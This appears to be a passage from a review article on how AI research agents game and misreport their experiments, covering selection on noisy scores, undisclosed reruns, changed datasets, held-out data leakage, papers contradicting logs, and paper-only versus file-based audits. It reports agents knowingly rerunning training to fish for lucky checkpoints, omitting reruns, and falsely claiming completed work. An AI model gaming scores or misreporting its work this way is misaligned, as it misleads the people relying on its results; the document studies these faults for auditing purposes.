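*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect. Four agents spent 104 hours training a small language model and requested 255 full evaluations of 174 versions. When the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones. The average difference was 0.4 points and the largest was 1.1, on a scale where the final model scored 66.1. The published result does not rest on lucky first scores, because Zhou and colleagues fixed the selection rule before the start. They averaged the chosen model's score over several evaluations and also tested it on tasks that the agents did not know existed.

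A search's winners can score higher or lower when they are re-evaluated. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), all three finalists from an evolutionary search scored 0.096 to 0.179 lower on fresh seeds, but all three from a random search scored 0.022 to 0.108 higher. Selection on noisy scores could explain the drops but not the rises. The new set of seeds may have changed the scores for other reasons, so a drop in a single re-evaluation is weak evidence of selection.

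### Tuning in response to scores

In keep-or-revert loops such as autoresearch, each change builds on the last one that raised the score. If the loop scores every change on the same examples, each round is another chance to keep a change that suits those examples only by luck.

Hu and Tang measured how much selecting the best rewrite can inflate a score in loops where a language model rewrote its own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small selection set. They also scored the instructions on 600 examples that the loop never used. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the unused examples when the selection set had 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

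After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, so the loop was mostly choosing among harmful changes. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh examples removed the bias on average, but an individual estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points. An accurate estimate therefore requires enough fresh data as well as a clean split.

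Tuning on noise also affects which experiments an agent runs next. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, used logs of existing agent runs to compare the agents' conclusion about each experiment with the result the benchmark had recorded. They could do this for 310 experiments in a "speedrun", where agents try to train a small language model faster, and for 150 in Chip-Bench, where agents improve hardware designs.

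| Agent's conclusion | Beat the run's best so far (speedrun) | Beat the run's best so far (Chip-Bench) | A later experiment built on it (speedrun) | A later experiment built on it (Chip-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that was not real. Shi and colleagues explain that rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most changes to the configuration did. In Chip-Bench, experiments that the agents called improvements beat the previous best about as often as experiments they did not comment on.

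A lucky run can become the standard that later ideas have to meet, so an agent may drop a better idea that had only ordinary luck. In Chip-Bench, a fifth of the experiments that agents judged to be no improvement had actually beaten their best result. But later experiments built on 60% of the results judged this way, so the agents did not always abandon the idea.

The test is strict, since an experiment could improve on its own starting point without beating the best result of the whole run. It also covers few projects, and the speedrun figures come from at most eight runs. In the same logs, Shi and colleagues judged that agents using GPT models had manipulated the evaluation in four cases on another benchmark. In three of these, the agents sought a lucky score by rerunning one recipe with different seeds and keeping the best result.

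### Code, thresholds and data from dropped work

An agent can abandon a branch and still use what it produced. For example, it might choose a threshold by looking at test scores, then copy that threshold into a new branch. The new branch may use the test set only once, and its log may show no problem, but the test data has already influenced the method through the threshold.

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous program that carried an assumption over in this way. The project was meant to recognise songs at live concerts by the band Goose, and the program had branched off into detecting improvisation. When it had no start and end times for the musical sections, it treated the first and last ninety seconds of a recording as composed and the middle as improvised. In a check on 38 recordings, the detector repeatedly mistook composed passages for improvisation,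 and Meiklejohn stopped the work.

The written method for a second attempt ruled out the ninety-second assumption, but the program's new code used it again. The error spread into later analyses, figures and two draft blog posts. The method also reserved 25 recordings for a final test. The program opened 22 of them while still developing its approach, because only a label in a data file marked them as off limits.

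After Meiklejohn removed both attempts from the project folder, 1,120 of their files remained in shared storage. A later attempt had loaded 131 of these while calculating a cutoff. In this case, removing them changed the cutoff only slightly. But the program had kept no record of where its files came from, so nobody could have known how much they affected the cutoff without finding them and repeating the calculation.

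Old results can also distort the reported result if they are mixed with new ones. Zhang and Zhao found a later rerun of some experiments in the same folder as the originals, with nothing to indicate which set was current. Merging the two sets raised Orcetra's share of wins over its competitors from 57.1% to 61.2%. Orcetra's scores had barely changed in the rerun, but its competitors had scored worse because the computer was busier.

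### More work on the new method than on the baseline

An agent that spends twenty runs on its own method and one on the baseline gives its method an advantage unrelated to the idea. If the agent reports the best test score for each method, the advantage from luck alone averages 1.87*s*. With five baseline runs the average advantage shrinks to 0.71*s*, and with twenty it disappears, provided that both methods are equally noisy.

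Selecting on validation data does not solve this problem. Suppose twenty tuning runs really raise the new method's accuracy from 80% to 82%, and the same tuning would do the same for the baseline. If the agent runs the baseline only with default settings, the paper will report a two-point improvement. Both accuracies are correct, but the difference between them comes from tuning. The omitted runs would show how much tuning each method had.

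In Zhang and Zhao's case, unequal computing time inflated the result more than selection on the test set did. Orcetra appeared to beat two established systems, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 57.1% of 513 datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. But it checked the time only before starting a new candidate and let running candidates finish, so it used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML. Zhang and Zhao repeated part of the comparison with an enforced time limit, equal computing power and selection on validation data. Orcetra's share of wins on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its differences from the other systems were no longer significant. Selection on test data accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the fall, and unequal computing time for most of the rest.

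A baseline can also be broken. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four projects given to a pipeline of six agents. In one, the coding agent rewrote an existing method, Dreamer, as the baseline and accidentally gave it dummy rewards, so part of it learned nothing. The baseline performed 95% below published levels, and almost any method would have beaten it. The pipeline's evaluation stage identified the problem, and the project did not lead to a paper.

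### Changing the question after a failure

Only one of the four projects led to a published paper, and its question changed along the way. The project originally aimed to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. The pipeline's hypothesis was that such prompts would create a conflict in the model, making it refuse in some answers and comply in others. The proposed detector samples several answers to the same prompt, groups them by meaning, and calculates their *semantic entropy*, which is higher when the answers are more spread out across the groups.

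The pipeline began with five hypotheses, all predicting that the detector would work. When the first one failed, the agent in charge of revisions turned the project into a study of why the method fails, with seven new hypotheses. According to the paper, the method fails because well-trained models refuse jailbreaks in almost identical words, so their answers have low entropy and the detector classifies the prompt as harmless. The Agents4Science 2025 conference accepted the paper.

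A change of plan is legitimate if the paper discloses it. This abstract discloses the change by giving the original hypothesis and reporting that the detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks. Presenting the failure as the original prediction would have been HARKing.

The new explanation also needs evidence beyond the results that suggested it. One revised hypothesis is that semantic entropy will do worse than simpler measures on JailbreakBench, the benchmark in the original first hypothesis. If the pipeline had already produced that result, the hypothesis only restates it. Another revised hypothesis predicts the same failure on a second benchmark, HarmBench. This tests the explanation if the agents had not yet run the detector on HarmBench. An auditor could check that from the order of events in the log.

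Changing the question also changed which results would help the paper. At first, the agents had a reason to look for settings that made the detector work. After the change, a poor detector made the paper stronger, so they had less reason to look. This is the same problem as the neglected baseline, with the detector in the baseline's place. Two of the AI reviewers noted that the study covered only one variant of the method, and one of them was also concerned about how the agents had calibrated it. The abstract limits its conclusion to this variant.

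Another of the projects planned to combine a particular kind of tree search with a model of an uncertain environment. When training took too long, the coding agent replaced the search with a simpler standard technique but kept the method's original name. The evaluation agent called the name a misnomer and wrote that "this journey should be documented transparently." A paper that kept the name and left out the change would have credited the results to a method that nobody had tested.

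Trehan and Chopra report that the pipeline's automated drafts consistently emphasised positive results and played down serious limitations, and that people had to step in to make the published paper transparent. It is therefore unclear how fully the pipeline would have reported the failed detector on its own.

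## How often do research agents leave work out of their reports?

No study has yet produced a general rate of omission. A few evaluations have found agents leaving out runs or changes to their data, but the samples are small. The larger studies mostly count claims that the agent's files do not support, rather than work missing from the report.

### Undisclosed reruns

The most direct evidence comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can invent machine-learning techniques as good as recent human ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results. Two agents, one running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new method of *post-training*, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. The method had to beat a strong existing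 baseline. Owen and Bye compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

Neither agent came close. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. According to the transcripts, both agents knew that the repeats would make their results look better than they were. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

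Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns in passing, and only for some metrics. A reader who noticed the remark would know that some results had been selected, but would have no reason to suspect this of the other metrics.

The selection changed Fable 5's conclusion. Its method did not improve performance, and the improvement it claimed came from random variation. Sol's method did produce a small gain, generously assessed at 35% of SDPO's. Owen and Bye lowered that figure to 15% by counting only the part of the gain within the task's scope and adjusting for the method's slower training. Because the drop includes the training adjustment, it does not show how much the reruns contributed.

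Owen and Bye think the agents were probably gaming their scores, but leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The transcripts are better evidence of why the agents did the reruns than of why they left them out of their reports. An agent that knowingly inflates its score may still omit the reruns for another reason, such as having lost track of them by the time it writes the report.

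Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra built its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO without mentioning it, so it left out a source rather than a run. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a different change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. If the write-up does not mention the failed attempt, it is an unreported abandoned branch.

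The finding about reruns is based on two write-ups for one task. If they were a random sample of agent projects, two out of two would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for the true rate. But the task was unusually well suited to this kind of selection, because the agents had a number to beat, noisy results and plenty of computing time.

### Undisclosed changes to the data

Luo and colleagues found a different kind of omission, in which agents changed the dataset. They ran 20 projects on each of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 with 20% or 30% of the test labels flipped, so accuracy much above 80% or 70%, respectively, would be suspicious.

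For Agent Laboratory, the two undisclosed changes described earlier, one to a subset and one to synthetic data, give a rate of 10%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 1% to 32%. This rate applies to one system on one task.

Five of the 20 projects (25%) by The AI Scientist v2 used synthetic data or a subset of the original dataset. Three of these reported an accuracy of 100%, one reported 97.5%, and one reported 80.3%, barely above its limit of 80%. Luo and colleagues write that the papers "sometimes" did not disclose the change, but they give no count, so the rate of undisclosed changes is unknown.

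A changed dataset is easy to spot when the reported score is impossibly high. The Agent Laboratory project with synthetic data reported 66%, below the highest possible accuracy of 70%, so checking the score alone would not have caught the change. In an ordinary project, nobody knows this maximum, so even a score of 97% might not raise suspicion.

These papers may not have left out any runs. Presenting a result from a subset as if it came from the full benchmark is misattribution, and counting it as an unreported experiment would mix two different faults.

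Luo and colleagues also ran their test with two equally valid metrics, one of them made to look worse, on 40 projects by The AI Scientist v2. Twenty-two projects reported both metrics. Sixteen (40%) reported neither of the metrics the task asked for, and used substitutes such as training loss or the F1 score, another measure of classification performance. The other two reported only the less favourable metric, so this doesn't suggest that the system was hiding bad results.

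### Papers that do not match the recorded work

The largest study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is a benchmark of 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Lee and colleagues built it with ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. For each problem, a scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete.

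A judge based on GPT-6 Astra checked each submission against a list of integrity requirements that the agents had received in advance. For example, every number in the paper had to trace to a log entry. The judge examined each submission four times, and a requirement counted as met only if the judge found it met at least three times. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one requirement, and many failed several.

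| Problem | Submissions, of 135 | Lowest and highest count for one agent, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | 0 and 15 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | 0 and 14 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | 1 and 12 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | 1 and 4 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 0 and 5 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | 0 and 5 |
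| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | 0 and 1 |

None of these categories counts runs that an agent carried out and left out of the paper. A false claim of completed work is the reverse, since the paper describes something the agent did not do. Numbers that contradict the evidence can have several causes. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers in some of these submissions, about four in five of the unsupported ones were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The 23 submissions that used held-out data in development come closest to unreported work, because looking at that data makes post-hoc selection possible. The count does not show how many of them then selected and reported a favourable result.

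A separate list specified the files that had to accompany the paper, including a plan written before the evaluation runs, training logs for each seed, and a record of attempted work. A complete record would have revealed the abandoned branches. The judge found the required files or records inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, but this total covers every kind of file, so it does not show how many agents failed to record their abandoned attempts.

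Lee and colleagues also read the traces of 64 submissions themselves. In 58, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but documented it or settled for a worse solution instead of trying to meet it. In 21, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

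An agent can claim completeness by mistake. In one example, Fable 5 planned to evaluate four families of kernels (mathematical functions used in its method) at each of two settings, 6 and 7. The script that launched the experiments included these families only at setting 7, so the four experiments at setting 6 never ran. The agent then wrote a program to check whether all the runs had finished, but it took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" completed runs, and the agent relied on this in its later reviews.

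These four were planned but never run, so they don't count as unreported experiments. An auditor could find the gap only by comparing the runs with the original plan, because matching runs to claims would not reveal it and the "41/41" in the log would suggest that the work was complete.

In another example from the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its method had failed to meet its objectives. The method beat the baseline when the agent held back a fifth of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. It also missed a data-efficiency target and did worse on all three materials used to test transfer. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper around these outcomes, which Lee and colleagues criticise as giving up on the objectives.

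The figure of 114 depends on how strict the test is and who applies it. If meeting 90% of the integrity requirements were enough, 31 submissions would pass instead of 21. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, is also one of the nine agents, and its submissions did best, with 11 of 15 passing. In a consistency check, it judged each of 52 submissions four times, and all four judgments agreed on whether the submission passed the integrity test in 86.5% of cases, compared with 69.2% for a judge based on Claude Opus 5.5. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge regrade 30 submissions, the second judge passed twice as many as the official judge.

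Lee and colleagues also compared the official judge with expert scientists. On the main question, whether a paper had achieved the goal of its follow-up, the judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' verdicts. But the scientists were assessing the papers' scientific success and quality, not whether the papers matched the logs, so their agreement is weak support for the integrity verdicts.

Earlier work has also focused on unsupported results. Lee and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, where roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalidated results. Neither this figure nor the 84% (114 of 135) from *Into the Unknown* measures the share of agents that hide experiments.

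### Agents that reported their failures

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two projects in which the agents' main faults were not omissions from their reports. They gave each of two unpublished conference papers' research questions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional GPU credits. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality, and the other was how to detect failures in a type of neural network. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

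The agents had reason to hide their failures, because they were instructed to send their drafts to AI reviewers for self-review, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. When their hypotheses failed on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, they presented the negative results as substantive findings. Kirgis and colleagues criticise this because the tests were too weak to support the conclusions. But it is the opposite of the file-drawer problem, in which negative results go unreported.

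Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring faults:

- poor judgment about what makes research publishable
- uncreative responses to flaws in the design
- failure to back out of dead ends
- poor awareness of time and budget
- drift from instructions

Concealing experiments is not among them. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a republished Nature Portfolio article about the study, adds that the system could run hundreds of experiments in a few days, caught its own fabrications and did not exploit loopholes in the task.

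This is evidence that agents don't always omit bad results, but it does not establish that the two papers accounted for all of the hundreds of runs. A paper can report that a hypothesis failed and still omit analyses in which it fared differently. Both agents also dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, and an auditor would want to know whether the papers mention those targets. An auditor can check this for one project, because Kirgis and colleagues released its logs and the agent's paper. They withheld the other project's logs and agent-written paper because the human paper on the same question was not yet public.

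Two projects would be too few to rule out a common problem even if both papers were complete. If half of all agent papers left out something important, there would still be a one-in-four chance that two papers chosen at random left out nothing important.

### Stable estimates and changed conclusions

A social science study has a larger sample and separately measures the analyses an agent runs and the conclusion it draws. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same survey data. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the project 20 times, from research design to written conclusion, with no memory of its earlier attempts.

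Such a question leaves many choices open, including which countries to study, how to measure immigration and which statistical model to fit. Alizadeh and colleagues call each combination of choices a specification. They counted how many specifications each project's written plan implied and how many the agent or team ran. For comparison with the agents, they used a random sample of 20 human teams.

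| | Average number planned | Average number run |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 9.8 | 15.9 |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 52.9 |
| Codex | 18.6 | 17.9 |

Claude Code therefore had many results to choose from in each project. On average, 19% of its estimates supported the hypothesis at the usual level of statistical significance, 4% significantly contradicted it, and the rest were inconclusive. At those averages, a project with 53 specifications would contain about ten that supported the hypothesis. An agent that reported only those ten could make the evidence look strong. Under neutral instructions, however, Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in only 10% of projects.

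Alizadeh and colleagues tried to bias the agents in two ways. First, they gave them the prior views of a researcher opposed to immigration. This changed which methods the agents chose, but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Among the human teams, researchers' prior views were associated with both their specifications and their reported conclusions.

The agents' second instruction was to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again barely changed, but the share of projects in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. A project normally has a rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, for example that four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Claude Code left this rule out rather than loosening it to get the desired answer.

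The stable estimates indicate that the agent did not respond to the instruction by running a biased set of analyses. But they are weak evidence about selective reporting, because the comparison covers the estimates from the models that the agent ran. If it ran 53 specifications and emphasised the five most favourable, the distribution of all 53 would stay the same. The change in the conclusions is more relevant because it shows that an agent can misrepresent a sound set of analyses when someone asks it to. It does not show how often an agent would do so unprompted, and the 10% under neutral instructions suggests that Claude Code seldom overstated this hypothesis.

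### Why the findings differ

The studies gave agents different goals and examined different parts of their work.

| Study | What the agents had to do | Who examined the work | What they assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | Beat a strong baseline | Researchers at Epoch AI | Reruns, novelty and whether the gains were real |
| Luo and colleagues | Develop a classification method | The researchers who set the task | Changed data and choice of metrics |
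| Lee and colleagues | Meet a scientist's conditions for a follow-up | A model, with human checks | Agreement between the paper, code and logs |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | Authors of a human paper on the same question | Research quality, with a separate analysis of the logs |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Test a fixed hypothesis on existing data | The researchers who set the task | Specifications, estimates and conclusions |

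How often agents leave work out probably depends heavily on the goal they are given. In InnovationEval, a method that didn't beat the baseline counted as a failure, so the agents had a reason to keep rerunning it. In Kirgis and colleagues' projects, an agent could write a paper about a negative result. Alizadeh and colleagues gave neutral instructions that did not reward either answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour fits this explanation. It left its reruns out of the InnovationEval write-up, but in one *Into the Unknown* project it reported that its method had missed its targets. With only one case of each, the difference could also be chance, or Sol may generally be more likely to report a missed target than to mention reruns.

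Retraining a language model gives a slightly different score each time, so an agent can also improve its result by repeating the training without changing anything. A standard regression on fixed survey data gives the same estimate every time, so the agent has to change the specification to get a different one. That takes more effort and leaves a visible difference in the code.

The choice of model also makes a difference. In *Into the Unknown*, where all the agents worked on the same problems, GPT-6 Astra failed the integrity test on 4 of 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11. The other six agents failed on all 15. But Lee and colleagues ran the models in different agent software, so the gaps may not come from the models alone. Session length seems to explain little, since they found no association within the same agent between running time and the share of integrity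 requirements that a submission met.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the researchers were looking for. People found the reruns in InnovationEval by reading the write-ups critically and checking them against the transcripts. A judge asked to check whether the reported numbers have a source can pass a paper that omits twenty reruns, because the best run is a valid source for the number in the paper. Reviewers who grade the quality of the research may not look for omitted runs at all.

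### What a general rate would require

None of these studies combines the three things needed to estimate how often agents leave out something important: a sample of projects that resembles how people actually use these systems; a complete list of each project's runs, including failed ones, to compare with the write-up; and a review that separates consequential omissions from crashes and quick trials.

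Experiments on simulated data can solve part of this problem, because the researchers know the true answer and can count how often an agent reports a false finding. But a false finding can also come from bad luck or a poor method, so the rate of false findings is not the same as the rate of omitted runs.

A sample of published papers would not be enough either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many to a conference, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Auditing the accepted papers could reveal runs missing from them, but not the rejected projects that the developer never disclosed.

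## Can an auditor who reads only the paper find the omission?

A *paper-only audit*, in which a person or model sees only the write-up, usually can't find the omission because projects with very different histories can produce the same paper. The auditor can look for indirect signs of a hidden search, but most of these are signs of incorrect numbers, and a paper that omits runs may contain no incorrect numbers.

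### One run or fifty

Suppose two agents each report that a new way of training an image classifier reaches 81% accuracy. The first agent trained one model, using a method whose true accuracy is 81%. The second trained fifty variants, each with a true accuracy of 78.75%, and reported the best score. If measured scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of fifty will average 2.25 points above the true accuracy, or 81%. Each agent describes one method, one configuration and one score. If the two papers are identical, an auditor who sees nothing else has to reach the same verdict on whether each omits experiments, and will be wrong about one.

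The auditor can still estimate how likely a hidden search is. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(paper | hidden search) / P(paper | no hidden search).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, both histories were equally likely to produce this paper, so reading the paper doesn't help the auditor decide which one did. A sign is useful only if it is much more common in papers with a hidden search than in papers without one. Whoever writes the paper also controls many of the possible signs. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) points out that human authors can leave out failed experiments and emphasise favourable configurations.

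Reading more papers does not always help. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves this for whole collections of studies. Each study has a true effect *H*, and an honest researcher reports a test statistic *T* = *H* + *Z*, where *Z* is normal noise with variance 1. Suppose the true effects also follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and every researcher computes two statistics and reports the larger. The reported statistics then have the distribution of

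*Z*₁ + max(*Z*₂, *Z*₃),

where *Z*₁ is the true effect and the maximum is the noise left after selection. Now take an honest literature in which the true effects are distributed as max(*Z*₂, *Z*₃) and the noise is *Z*₁. Its reported statistics have exactly the same distribution, so no test of them can tell the two literatures apart, however many studies there are.

Whether the auditor can find the omission depends on how much the true effects vary. If researchers report the largest of *k* statistics with correlation *ρ*, the selection is undetectable when the true effects include a normal component with a variance of at least (1 − *ρ*)(1 − 1/*k*). For fifty independent tries, this threshold is 0.98, about the variance of the noise. It is lower for correlated tries, such as reruns scored on the same test examples. If no study has a true effect, however, reporting the best of eight is detectable,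 because the reported statistics have a variance of 0.37, and without selection the variance cannot be below 1.

### Impossible and inconsistent numbers

The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) uses the fact that the mean of *N* whole numbers is always a multiple of 1/*N*. If 25 people rate something on a whole-number scale, the mean can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.47. Accuracy on 500 test images likewise moves in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so no single run can score 81.3%. On 10,000 images the steps are 0.01 points, so every score with two decimals is possible.

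An auditor can also check scores against each other, as *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) proposes. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the positives and 80% of the negatives right on a test set with 100 of each. Its accuracy must be 85%. If the paper gives 88%, at least one number is wrong or comes from a different experiment. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes software that automates such tests. Its developers had already used similar tests to find systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers on detecting blood vessels in images of the retina.

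These checks can expose some fabricated numbers and might hint at a changed dataset. In the experiment where Luo and colleagues corrupted the test labels, the test set had 10,000 examples, so only about one accuracy in a hundred should be a whole percentage. Five of the 20 Agent Laboratory projects reported a whole percentage. Two of these were the projects that had secretly changed the dataset, but Luo and colleagues found nothing unusual in the other three, whose agents may have rounded. These checks can't detect omitted runs, because the best of fifty runs is still a real score on a real test set.

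A program called statcheck searches an article for results in a standard format, such as "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05", recalculates each p value from the other numbers, and flags any mismatch that rounding can't explain. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran it on 30,717 articles for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Of the articles with results it could read, half had at least one inconsistent p value, and one in eight had an error that changed whether a result counted as significant.

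Such errors may be related to omissions, but only loosely. They were more common among p values reported as significant, which could reflect a bias towards significant results. Nuijten and colleagues also discuss a survey in which psychologists who admitted to rounding p values down also tended to admit to more common practices, such as not reporting every condition. This link may not hold for agents, since a script can print a correct p value for the best of fifty analyses. Statcheck also usually can't read tables, where machine-learning papers put most of their results.

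### Results just below a threshold

If researchers keep trying analyses until p falls below 0.05, published p values may pile up just under 0.05. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* looked at p values text-mined from published articles and concluded that p-hacking was widespread. But p-hacking does not always produce a pile-up. Bishop and Thompson (2016), in *Problems in using p-curve analysis*, simulated researchers who measured several outcomes and reported only the significant ones. A bump appeared just below 0.05 only when the outcomes were correlated. Correlation kept each study's p values close together, so if most were slightly above 0.05, any that fell below it were only just below.

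Whether the omission is detectable also depends on the agent's stopping rule. Faridani shows that researchers leave a detectable jump at the significance threshold if they report their first result when it is significant and otherwise try again and report the larger of the two. Researchers who always report the largest of a fixed number of results leave no jump. Pipelines that run a fixed number of experiments and then pick the best are closer to the second case. An agent that stops as soon as it beats a baseline is closer to the first, and a large set of its papers might show too many results just above the baseline.

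Even when there is a trace, it can be hard to detect. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) concludes that tests can be quite weak at detecting p-hacking. Faridani's test found distortions in 19,155 test statistics from economics articles but none in 17,680 from medical trials, and Faridani warns against reading a negative result as evidence of honesty. These methods also need many papers, so they can't tell an auditor which paper left something out.

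### Seeds, validation scores and computing time

If a paper reports only one random seed, the agent may have run just that one, or it may have run five and kept the best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer-science papers, then inspected the papers alongside their code and logs. They called a paper underpowered if its experiments were too limited, such as using one seed or one small dataset where it needed several.

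| Agent | Underpowered papers | Papers whose results or settings did not match the files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25.6% | 31% |
| Codex | 41.0% | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 82.1% | 77% |

Codex wrote many papers with thin evidence, often presenting them as pilot studies, but it rarely misreported what it had done. Thin evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a paper is accurate. Neither column counts omitted runs, so we cannot tell from the study how often a single reported seed was the best of several.

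A test score well above the validation score is a more specific sign that the agent selected on the test score, because selection inflates whichever score it is based on. But the auditor needs both scores, and in Luo and colleagues' corrupted-label experiment, only 12 of the 20 projects by Agent Laboratory and none of the 20 by The AI Scientist v2 reported a validation accuracy.

Computing time can show that a project involved more work than the paper describes. If an agent describes 12 runs of 40 minutes each but reports using 200 GPU-hours, 192 hours are unexplained, enough for 288 more runs. Those hours could have gone into other variants, crashes or preparing data. An agent could also avoid a gap by reporting only the time for the runs in the paper.

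The total computing time for a whole pipeline can at least limit how much hidden work is possible. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers in 417 hours on a cluster of 160 GPUs, which is an average of at most about 400 GPU-hours per paper. The average does not show how the hours were divided between papers. Too little computing time is a sign of fabrication rather than hidden work. Kimi Code spent an average of 4.1 hours on a project, compared with Claude Code's 13.0, and Zhang and colleagues connect this difference with Kimi Code's higher fabrication rate.

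Auditors can sometimes compare the paper with earlier drafts or public data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes AI re-analyses of published research. One paper had dropped a test from an earlier public version, and the test still found no effect when the researchers repeated it. In another paper, researchers examined several ways of constructing the sample, and only the published one gave a significant result. Neither pattern proves selective reporting, because authors can have good reasons that they did not write down, and analyses can change during peer review.

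### AI reviewers that read only manuscripts

A language model can weigh many signs at once, but it is still limited if it reads only the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues scored their 117 papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which sees only the manuscript and uses the 0–10 scale of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They then had agents review the same papers with access to the code and logs. The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. The two settings used different reviewers and instructions, so these results don't show how much of the change came from access to the files.

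The reviewer that saw only the manuscript scored Claude Code's papers higher than Codex's (5.45 to 4.93), although mismatches with the files were six times as common in Claude Code's papers. When reviewers could see the files, the gap almost disappeared (4.60 to 4.51).

The FARS papers show a similar difference. The manuscript-only reviewer gave 102 of them an average score of 5.06. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers to review the papers along with their code, logs and raw outputs, and the 282 reviews averaged 3.17. The two averages come from different reviewers as well as different material. The volunteers flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers. Their list of such problems included fabricated results and invented citations but had no separate category for omitted runs.

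### The same auditor with and without the files

Luo and colleagues used one auditor and changed only what it could read. They studied four flaws: unsuitable choice of benchmarks, leakage of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and post-hoc selection. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half with the flaw and half without. The auditor, a May 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to decide whether each project had the flaw and explain its answer.

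In one setting the auditor received the task description, the paper and a list of things to look for. In the other it also received the trace logs and code, which for post-hoc selection covered every configuration the system had tried. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of flawed projects that the auditor flagged, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of sound projects that it flagged.

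| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | TPR | FPR | Accuracy, with traces and code | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
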